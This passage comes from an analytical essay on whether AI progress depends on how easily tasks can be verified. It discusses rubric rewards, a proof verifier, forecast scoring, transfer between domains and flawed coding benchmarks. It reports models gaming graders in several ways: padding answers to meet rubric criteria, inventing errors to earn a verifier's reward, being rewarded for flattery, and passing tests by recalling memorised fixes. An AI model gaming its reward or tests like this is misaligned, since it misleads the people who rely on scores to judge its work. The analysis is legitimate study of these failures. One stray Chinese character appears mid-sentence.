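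*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) scores open-ended writing against reference texts, using one reward for content and another for style. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with both rewards averaged 31.1 on five benchmarks of conversation and instruction-following. It averaged 28.3 when trained without the style reward and 18.1 when trained without the content reward.

### Grading whole proofs

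DeepSeek considered mathematical proofs too hard to judge and left them out of R1's training in January 2025. In July, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which require proofs several pages long. Three former medallists gave its proofs 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI's researchers said the result had required going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards.

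They did not explain how they had graded proofs during training. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), team member Sheryl Hsu credited "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers". *Rethinking Verifiability* speculates that the labs had a model compare each proof with one written by an expert. Another team member, Alex Wei (not the Jason Wei of verifier's law), called mathematics "fairly objective", because people can agree more easily on whether a proof is correct than on whether a poem is good. Olympiad proofs therefore meet the objective truth criterion, but they lacked a fast and scalable check.

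In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) trained a verifier to grade proofs. They began with 17,503 contest problems and had mathematicians score a sample of AI-written proofs. A complete proof scored 1, a sound one with small gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. They then trained the verifier to list a proof's errors and predict the expert's score. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

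The verifier could earn this reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right score and reporting errors that didn't exist. DeepSeek closed this loophole by adding a second grader that checks whether the reported errors exist. The second grader's average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores.

The proof-writing model also had to grade itself, and the reward combined both jobs:

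reward = 0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment × quality of the self-assessment

Suppose the verifier scores a proof 0.5. If the model's self-assessment acknowledges the gaps and describes them well, the total reward is 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. If it rates the proof as perfect, it is off by 0.5, and the total is at most 0.50. For a worthless proof, an honest self-assessment gets 0.24 and a false claim of success gets nothing. The model therefore gets the most reward by finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes.

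As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and people could not label the proofs fast enough. DeepSeek had the verifier examine each new proof many times and had the second grader check the errors it reported. The lowest score with enough confirmed reports became the proof's label. This works because confirming a reported error is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced all the human ones.

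The finished model solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on DeepSeek's own verifier. The system used a great deal of computing, because for each problem it kept a pool of 64 proofs, checked every proof 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds.

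Proofs thus went from unsuitable to trainable at DeepSeek within a year. In this case, failing the criteria meant that training took extra work, and DeepSeek used expert labels, a second grader and many repeated checks.

### Forecasts with known outcomes

A forecast has a definite answer, but often nobody can check it for months. Developers can avoid the wait by asking the model about events that have already happened, provided they happened after its training data end.

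A suitable reward is 1 − (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the model gives and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 0.8 earns 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. If similar events happen 70% of the time, forecasts of 0.8 earn 0.78 on average, while forecasts of 0.7 earn 0.79, the highest possible average. The reward therefore favours honest probabilities, even though any single outcome is partly luck.

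Standard GRPO breaks this property because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. All the attempts in a group forecast the same event, so training pushes the forecasts up if the event happened and down if it didn't. Suppose a group's forecasts cluster around 0.8 and the true frequency is 0.7. Without the division, the strength of each push depends on how wrong the forecasts were. Weighted by how often they occur, the upward pushes come to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the downward ones to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the forecasts drift down towards 0.7. The division makes every push about equally strong. Since 70% of the pushes are upward, the forecasts then drift up, and the model learns to be overconfident. Variants of GRPO that skip the division avoid the problem.

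Another problem with resolved questions is that the model may have seen the outcome in its training data or in a search result, in which case it is repeating the answer rather than forecasting. Past events also show only what happened, so in Patel's election example they can't show which campaign decisions mattered.

### How graders fail

A model in training finds weaknesses in a rubric much as it does in a test suite. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In one, a weak grader gives credit for criteria that stronger graders mark as unmet. Using a better grader reduces this problem.

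The other kind persists even with a strong grader. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong graders given the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, but judges without the rubric preferred the responses from before training. The trained model had improved mainly at completeness and at criteria that can be met by including something, while its responses became less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A model can satisfy a criterion such as "mentions the risk of overcorrection" by adding a sentence, and adding more sentences doesn't lower its score unless the rubric penalises errors and padding.

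Gunjal, who led the original rubric experiments, is a co-author of this later paper. The paper weakens the case that HealthBench gains from rubric training reflect better medical advice, because HealthBench also scores responses by rubric. This doubt applies less to the gains on multiple-choice questions.

Reward models trained on human preferences have related faults. Gunjal and colleagues note that they tend to base their scores on length, formatting and the raters' biases. They can also learn to reward flattery. If raters prefer responses that agree with them, the reward model will score agreement higher, whether or not the user was right.

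### Transfer from checkable tasks

To predict progress from verifier's law, a forecaster must assume that models improve at a task mainly by training on that task. Strong transfer between tasks would break this assumption. Suppose a laboratory trains a model only on mathematics and code, and this raises its scores by 20 points in those subjects and by 16 points in legal advice, which nobody can train on directly. Verifiability would then be a poor predictor of which skills improve, even if the law's account of training were entirely correct.

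Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used a dataset called Guru to measure how training in one domain affects performance in others. They trained Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 problems from one of six domains, then tested them on all six. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved whichever domain the model was trained on. Scores on logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and questions about tables improved much less unless the model was trained on that domain. Even in mathematics and code, training on other domains helped mostly with the easier tests.

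Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already covered mathematics, code and science heavily, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out those abilities. This fits the finding that even random rewards can raise a Qwen model's mathematics scores. Some apparent transfer may therefore be a general effect of training rather than a skill carried from one domain to another. Compared with training on unfiltered mathematics problems, training only on the harder ones raised AIME scores by 5.9 points but lowered the score on a set of simple programming tasks from 82.3% to 73.1%.

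In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 open models and found that many with strong mathematics scores had not improved in other areas. The training method best predicted which ones had. To test its effect, they trained Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems by reinforcement learning on the answers and, separately, by imitation of a stronger model's written solutions.

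| Average score | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics benchmarks | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Four "non-reasoning" benchmarks | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Training by imitation damaged the model's other abilities, while reinforcement learning preserved or improved them. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations and word choices much less than imitation did, which would explain why the model forgot less.

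The improvement outside mathematics was uneven. Most of it came from one test of conversational question answering, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, while the score for following instructions rose from 69.2% to 70.0%. The study's summary measure, the Transferability Index, can also be misleading. It divides the average relative gain in other domains by the average relative gain in mathematics. A second imitation-trained model had an index of 741.5 for other reasoning tasks, although it became worse at two of the four, because its mathematics had barely improved and its score on one planning test had risen sharply from only 10.7%.

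A more basic limitation of both studies for this question is that all their benchmarks have answers that can be marked right or wrong, as do those in much of the newer work. Hu et al., in *Breaking Barriers*, found that gains transfer inconsistently and can vanish in domains with different reasoning patterns. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports more favourable results. Training a large Kimi model on 1,700 expert-built coding tasks improved its scores on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20.0 points. On one of them, made up of software builds that last several hours, longer than any training task, the model went from solving 1 of 20 tasks to solving 5. These gains show broad transfer within software, but both the training tasks and the benchmarks were checked automatically.

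*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained one model on mathematics with verifiable rewards and another on chat with a reward model that never saw a reference answer. The two models scored almost the same on MATH-500, at 79.8% and 79.2%. The mathematics-trained model also gained about as much on a set of simple programming tasks as the chat-trained one (24.4 points and 23.8), although its training included almost no programming. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges responses to open-ended requests, the chat-trained model scored 77.0 and the mathematics-trained one 62.8, even after a correction for length and formatting.

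*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* supports the same conclusion. A model trained only on mathematics averaged 22.6 on open-ended benchmarks, compared with 30.7 for one trained on a mixture of mathematics and open-ended tasks. A model trained only on open-ended tasks averaged 49.8 on mathematics, close to the mixture's 51.9.

In these experiments, training on open-ended tasks greatly improved performance on checkable tasks, but training on checkable tasks did little for open-ended ones. The second result matters more here. The first is weaker evidence than it appears, because mathematics scores can rise under almost any reward. The second is also uncertain, because the judging model may favor the same kinds of responses as the reward model. Still, the evidence suggests that developers who want better open-ended responses must reward them directly, which again makes the quality of the grader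 important.

### Anthropic and Ord on less checkable skills

Small models trained for a few days may be a poor guide to results at the leading laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published in June 2026 according to Fortune (2026), offers evidence from one of them. It argues that every capability Anthropic can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". Toby Ord guessed that same month that less checkable skills follow a lower curve, which fits his earlier argument that reinforcement learning greatly improves a model at the tasks it practises but produces fewer unplanned abilities.

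Anthropic has reported impressive results on skills that are harder to check. Its model Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and asked its models what to do next. The best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

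Claude judged success in both cases, though in the second it could see how the session had turned out. The figures for code quality rest on the opinions of Anthropic's staff, who do not all agree. The open-ended tasks also closely resemble checkable ones. In the essay's main example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs and Claude had to find the cause. Nobody could have specified the solution in advance, but it was easy to check whether the crashes had stopped. A statement about every capability that Anthropic can measure also leaves out those it can't, and Ord's guess is mostly about those. The essay itself reports that large gaps remain in choosing which goals to pursue.

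The two positions may also be compatible. Suppose checkable skills rise from 10% to 90% over three years, and less checkable skills do the same a year later. The second group follows the same curve, as Anthropic believes, and is lower at every date, as Ord guessed. The positions would conflict only if the second group levelled off early. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, describes such an outcome, in which AI becomes extremely good at everything people build into a benchmark or training environment but still does worse at real work. Millidge thinks this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalises in practice. John Schulman of Thinking Machines agrees that if progress is slow, this is the most likely technical reason, and adds that weak judgement and an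 inability to check their own work still hold models back.

### Whether a rubric makes a task verifiable

A defender of verifier's law can reply that none of the successes with graders count against it, because writing a rubric or training a proof verifier makes a task verifiable, and the law predicts that AI will learn verifiable tasks. Wei's essay supports this reading, since it allows for preparation such as writing an answer key. The mathematics supports it too, because, as Gunjal and colleagues point out, an ordinary verifiable reward is a rubric with one criterion.

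The reply is sound for proofs, because mathematicians agree on which proofs are correct and DeepSeek built a faster way to reach the same verdict. It is weaker when developers replace the task with a different one. *Golden Goose* (2026) describes how to turn ordinary internet text, which no program can mark, into multiple-choice questions with nine options. This added more than 450,000 useful training examples in mathematics, code and science. A program could now check whether a model chose the right option, but explaining the subject well remained as hard to check as before. Mahmoud and colleagues' results are another example, because the trained model became better at satisfying the rubric but not at the task.

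The law becomes trivial if its defender accepts any grader that leads to improvement. *Rethinking Verifiability* treats even reinforcement learning from human feedback as a form of verification, in which the grader has no reference material. Under that definition, every task with a reward is verifiable, and the law means only that models learn from rewards.

Verifier's law remains testable if someone rates the grader before training begins. Raters could measure how often experts agree with each other, how often the grader agrees with them, how much each verdict costs, and whether people who never see the rubric prefer the responses it scores highly. The law would then predict that better graders produce faster learning. The HealthBench results fit this prediction, since the same model gained more when its grader used a reference answer than when it rated responses unaided, and gained the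 most when the grader used a rubric. These results come from one small model and one benchmark, but they show how the law could be tested.

On this reading, a task's verifiability can change. A forecaster who sorted tasks in January 2025 by whether a program could check them would have expected slow progress on proofs, and would have been wrong within a year. Forecasting progress on a task therefore means estimating how much expert labeling and computing a good grader would need, and whether experts agree well enough for anyone to build one. Grading proofs took some expert labels and a lot of computing, but for poetry or political strategy, more computing would not settle what the labels should be.

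## Where reasoning-model gains have landed on benchmarks

AI labs test their reasoning models in many domains, so published scores offer a rough test of the weakest prediction, that verifiable tasks improve sooner than others. In September 2024, OpenAI published one of the cleanest early comparisons, between o1 and GPT-4o, an existing model that answers without long reasoning.

### o1 against GPT-4o

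The table uses the single-attempt scores that OpenAI published. Its last column shows the share of GPT-4o's errors that o1 removed. On MATH, for example, GPT-4o failed 39.7% of the problems and o1 failed 5.2%, so o1 removed 87% of the errors.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 60.3% | 94.8% | 87% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 72% |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 82% |
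| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 41% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 20% |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 69.1% | 78.2% | 29% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 63.8% | 73.9% | 28% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.0% | 90.8% | 23% |

In competitive programming, o1 raised the Codeforces rating from 808 to 1,673, or from the 11th to the 89th percentile of human competitors.

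The largest gains were in mathematics, physics and code, as verifier's law would suggest. But the gains differ by a factor of four even though a program can score every test in the table, so ease of checking doesn't seem to explain all of the difference. Physics and chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond have the same multiple-choice format, yet o1 removed twice as large a share of the errors in physics as in chemistry. (The biology figure means little because that subset probably has only 19 questions. OpenAI's majority-vote scores, 63.2% and 68.4%, equal 12 and 13 out of 19.) A plausible reason for these differences is that long reasoning helps most where an answer follows from many small steps, and less where the model has to know a fact or read an image correctly.

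Some of the gain also came from how o1 was used after training. OpenAI mostly ran o1 with the maximum thinking time and improved the results further by choosing among many attempts. On the AIME, o1 scored 74% with one attempt, 83% with a vote across 64 attempts, and 93% with a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points using a selection strategy and would have averaged 156 if the submissions had been chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection strategy, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. In that case the contest's grader identified the correct programs, which fits Greenblatt's point that an easy check helps a model during the work as well as in training.

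OpenAI's human preference test is more useful for comparing checkable and less checkable work, because it scored every domain the same way. People saw anonymous responses from GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1, to difficult open-ended prompts, and voted for the one they preferred. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not in some natural language tasks. This result supports the weakest prediction, at least for the first generation of reasoning models. It does not show that the language tasks were harder to train, because OpenAI may have trained on them less.

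### Equal pretraining, unequal scores

A new model usually differs from an old one in both pretraining and later training, so it is hard to tell which caused an improvement. To help separate the two,有 data are available from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). A loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40%.

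Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. The Japanese site oaoage lists the comparison from Kaplan's reply in *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
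| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index seems to share a scale with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1 on the ECI.

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, while GPT-4.5 scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o despite a clearly lower loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Lorica attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning on its chains of thought, according to the company's safety documentation. But the 22 points also include the effects of any other training after pretraining and of longer thinking time, so they are closer to an upper limit on what reinforcement learning contributed. Equal loss is also limited evidence of equal knowledge, because OpenAI measured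 it on code from its own projects. Two models could predict that code equally well but differ in what they know about medicine.

The comparison is strong evidence that training after pretraining can greatly raise a capability index. It gives little information about which kinds of task improved, because most of the tests behind such indexes have answers a program can check.

### Eight domains

The next table covers a wider range of work. The ratings in the third column are judgements based on Wei's definitions. The later figure for programming comes from OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the one for science from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the one for computer use from the Tencent Hy Frontier Team's *UI-Mate* (2026). The tests changed over the period, so the two figures in a row aren't directly comparable. A dash means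 no score is given.

| Domain | How it is scored | Wei's criteria | 2024 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Answer key; experts for proofs | With a key, all but graded reward | GPT-4o, 9.3% on the AIME; o1, 74.4% | DeepSeekMath-V2, 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam (2025) |
| Programming | Hidden tests | Fast and scalable; partly meets the rest | GPT-4o, 808 on Codeforces; o1, 1,673 | Best model, 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro (2026) |
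| Science questions | Answer key | All but graded reward, though guesses add noise | GPT-4o, 50.6% on GPQA Diamond; o1, 77.3% | Gemini 3.1, 44.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that also covers law (2026) |
| Computer use by screen | Program inspects the machine's final state | Most; graded only if the program credits partial progress | – | UI-Mate, 77.0% on OSWorld-Verified (2026) |
| Medical advice | Model applies physicians' rubrics (HealthBench) | Fast, scalable and graded; partly objective, noisy | – | 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 35.9% after rubric training (2025) |
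| Professional deliverables | Trained reviewers judge the whole product (GDPval) | Graded; partly objective, slow and hard to scale | – | – |
| Creative writing | People or models give ratings or preferences | Graded; weak on objective truth and noise | People did not prefer o1-preview in some language tasks | – |
| Translation into rare languages | Comparison with a reference, or bilingual judges | Graded; a reference makes it fast but noisy | – | – |

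The tasks in the top rows have the best record, but they also have far more scores because they are easier to check.

### Computer use, the clearest misfit

Computer use scores well on most of Wei's criteria, since a program can check whether a file has been renamed or a meeting moved. But in January 2026 METR reported that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use than in software, while mathematics and software had fairly similar horizons. METR named poor perception as one cause of the shorter horizons in computer use, which fits o1's small gains on questions with images.

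METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's tasks, which are mainly software tasks. The 95% confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to more than 20. A time horizon 40 to 100 times shorter than that estimate would be about 3 to 7 minutes. According to Lee, GPT-4 could do software tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2023.

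A gap this large can still be a delay rather than a permanent limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes similar exponential trends across domains, starting from different levels. Closing a 40-fold gap takes 5.3 doublings, and a 100-fold gap takes 6.6. If horizons in computer use double every six to seven months, as they have in software over the long run, computer use is about three to four years behind. A forecast based on how easy computer-use tasks are to check would have been substantially wrong.

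By August 2026 the gap had narrowed on short tasks. UI-Mate, a model with only 27 billion parameters and downloadable weights, completed 77.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a standard test of computer use, and 66.2% in a similar test on Windows. Converting these percentages into a time horizon requires knowing how long people take to do the same tasks, so the percentages alone don't show whether METR's ratio has fallen to 20, say, or to 5.

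Longer work remained much less reliable. The Tencent team built a benchmark of 100 office tasks across 41 applications that often require the model to carry information from one program to another. UI-Mate fully completed 41.0% of the tasks, up from 23.3% before training, although it made 76.9% of the possible progress. Small error rates can produce such a gap. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will finish a 30-step task only 40% of the time.

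The Tencent team's explanation of the difficulty resembles Patel's idea of grindability. A recording of someone using a computer is useful for this kind of training only if developers can recreate the starting state, carry out the actions and verify the result. Short tasks in a single application are the easiest to build, so they are common in the training data, while long tasks and recovery from mistakes remain rare.

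Another obstacle is that short requests leave out most of an office worker's templates, folders and naming habits. On 33 of the office tasks, showing UI-Mate one demonstration raised its full success rate from 17.2% to 35.4%. The demonstrations were successful runs of the same tasks, so they revealed much of the solution as well as the user's habits. Still, an exact check of the final state does not help when a model has to infer what the user wanted.

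### Tests that rest on judgement

HealthBench and GDPval, by contrast, cover valuable work that can't be graded with an answer key, so fast progress on them would be evidence against the weakest prediction. Experiments by Gunjal and colleagues already show that training can substantially raise a judged score on HealthBench. But HealthBench grades answers with a rubric, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that a model can learn to satisfy a rubric without giving better answers.

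A model cannot earn marks on GDPval just by mentioning each item on a list. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that experts in each field write GDPval's tasks privately and that trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. Polished formatting might still impress those reviewers. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive, which is why few benchmarks use it.

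Even a steep rise on GDPval would be hard to interpret, because professional work mixes parts that a program could check with parts that need judgement. Suppose reviewers give half the marks in a financial report for correct figures and half for sound advice. If a model's score for figures rises from 40 to 90 while its score for advice stays at 50, its total rises from 45 to 70. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic and spreadsheets could cause the whole gain, but a reader who saw only the total would wrongly conclude that judgement had improved quickly. Rubrics allow a separate score for each criterion, so researchers could sort HealthBench's criteria into those with a definite answer, such as the right dose, and those without one, such as a suitable tone, and compare how fast each group improves.

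Creative writing has fewer parts that a program can check. A program can count the lines of a sonnet, but readers disagree about whether the sonnet is good. The vote on o1-preview suggests that early reasoning training did not help with every language task, though it dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about models two years later.

Translation into rare languages could help to separate the effects of checking and data. The same method can score translations into French and into a language with few written texts, by comparing each with a reference translation. If the same model improves much faster in French, the difference in progress probably comes from the amount of text available, because the check is equally easy to run in both. (It may be noisier in the rare language if fewer people can write good references.)

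### What a passing score on SWE-bench meant

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard measure of models' programming ability. Each of its 500 problems is a reported fault in an open-source Python project. The model edits the code, and hidden tests check that the fault is gone and nothing else has broken. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems. The benchmark looked like a good example of a task that developers had made easy to verify.

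In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know why models still failed the remaining problems. It audited 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that required details that weren't in the problem description. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

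About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If nobody could solve them fairly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models were close to it. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem did not ask for. The model's reasoning included a detail from the project's release notes, that a later version had introduced this parameter. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts, because the projects are public and were in the training data.

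Those 31 problems are 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-month rise. A reader therefore could not tell whether a six-point rise came from better programming or better recall. Memory may not have caused the rise, since earlier models may have remembered some of the same fixes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that passes 80.3% of the tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests cover too little to reject incomplete fixes. Human reviewers chose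 this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the whole benchmark, while an automated audit put the figure at 4.1%.

These flaws concern the low-noise criterion. Both benchmarks had automatic checks that gave definite verdicts, but it took repeated reviews by experienced engineers to find out how often those verdicts were wrong. The rapid 57-point rise on SWE-Bench Pro probably still reflects real progress, since it is too large for the 30% of tasks that are broken to explain, but the exact score is much less informative. METR also reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it.

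### Why easy checks dominate the record

Wei's essay supports verifier's law by noting that most past benchmarks were easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. Both observations are correct, but they do not show that easy verification caused the success. Suppose researchers build 100 benchmarks, 95 easy to verify and 5 hard to verify, and AI solves 80% of each kind. It then solves 76 of the first kind and 4 of the second, so 95% of the solved benchmarks are easy to verify even though ease of verification made no difference. Testing for an effect requires the success rate on benchmarks that are hard to verify, and there are too few of those for a reliable estimate.

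Benchmarks favor checkable tasks for good practical reasons, since they have to compare many models cheaply and give the same result to anyone who runs them. METR chose tasks with clear success criteria that a program can evaluate. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI itself runs tests of mathematics, chess puzzles, factual questions and coding. The index also includes GDPval and a creative writing test, but Epoch AI gets those results from other sources. An index made mainly of checkable tests can rise quickly while performance on tasks outside it hardly improves.

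Designers also choose tasks by difficulty. METR acknowledges that it mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do within one or two years. A benchmark full of tasks that stay impossible for 20 years would be little use for comparing this year's models. AI therefore soon solves most benchmarks partly because it is improving and partly because designers guessed well which tasks it would soon be able to do.

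Task length further limits what benchmarks include. METR pays people at least $50 an hour to do its tasks so that it knows how long each takes, and Lee calculates that a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Long projects also tend to involve changing goals, work with colleagues and disagreement about the result. Lee expects a growing gap between the capabilities that researchers can measure and those that people care about.

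The history of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also weakens Wei's argument. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. The practical maximum is about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. MMLU answers are very easy to check, and AI has in effect solved the test, but most of the rise came before the first reasoning models. Better pretraining can therefore solve an easily checked benchmark without any training that uses the check as a reward.

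Selection can also happen through training. METR points out that anything a program can grade can become a reinforcement learning task, so it is hard to build a gradable test that doesn't overestimate how well models do in real use. A laboratory can train on thousands of tasks that resemble the benchmark. This is consistent with verifier's law, since easy checking makes such training possible. But the benchmark score then measures performance on the kind of task the model trained on, and may be a weak guide to performance on related work that is hard to score.

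### Data, priorities and pretraining

The timing of recent progress gives some support to the idea that reinforcement learning caused it. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview. That date is an estimate, and Epoch AI says the acceleration roughly coincides with reasoning models and the labs' increasing focus on reinforcement learning.

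In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

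Ease of checking alone cannot explain when the most impressive gains in mathematics came, because mathematics was just as easy to check in 2024 as in 2026. According to a summary of Pachocki's essay in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. Pachocki thinks that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. Raschka similarly describes pretraining as supplying knowledge and later training as giving the model access to it. On that view, a better base model occasionally solves harder problems, and reinforcement learning can then make it solve them frequently.

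In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in open-weight models came from lower pretraining loss and how much from other sources. Ivanov used a simple formula to predict the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their pretraining loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points by which the best open-weight models improved each year. The formula cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from other causes of this rise, such as longer thinking or better examples to imitate, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

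Training data favour some domains before any reinforcement learning starts. As Cheng and colleagues suggest, pretraining covers mathematics, code and science heavily, while there is much less good data on operating a screen. Programming has easily checked results, plenty of examples and simple practice environments. Computer use is also fairly easy to check but lacks the other two, and it progressed far more slowly. It is the most informative case because it is one of the few where the proposed causes of progress can be separated. Training on checkable tasks could also improve performance on other tasks, which would make the record harder to interpret, though experiments so far have found little such transfer to open-ended work.

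Commercial priority also makes it harder to tell how much verifiability explains the gains. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* groups the models' improvements under headings that include professional work, factuality, coding and computer use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) emphasises coding, finance and the sciences. Companies buy help with such work, so laboratories have reason to pay for training data in these areas. Coding is easy to check, while professional work often is not. If both improve quickly, the reason may be that a laboratory with enough money at stake will hire experts to write rubrics and grade examples. Slow progress in rare-language translation or poetry could likewise mean only that few customers would pay for either.

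## Studies that compare checkable work with work needing judgement

Benchmark records do not separate several possible causes of progress. A better test gives the same models both checkable work and work needing judgement, or grades the same work by two standards. By late 2026, METR, OpenAI and Epoch AI had each published evidence of roughly this kind. Models generally did worse when the work or the grading required human judgement, but it is less clear that the lack of an automatic check was the reason.

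### Differences among checkable tasks

AI agents do much better on some tasks than on others that take people equally long. Greenblatt suggests that they do best on software tasks that take little effort to verify and need few new ideas. In 2026 a member of the forum LessWrong tested this description and many simpler ones on METR's task suite.

The test has to allow for length, since longer tasks are usually harder. METR's method predicts a model's success rate from length alone:

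predicted success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes people, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and *b* = 0.8, the model should succeed at 75% of one-hour tasks and 50% of four-hour tasks. The residual is the actual success rate minus the predicted rate. The table shows four invented tasks.

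| Human time | Can the agent check its score cheaply? | Predicted | Actual | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Yes | 75% | 85% | +10 |
| 1 hour | No | 75% | 70% | −5 |
| 4 hours | Yes | 50% | 65% | +15 |
| 4 hours | No | 50% | 40% | −10 |

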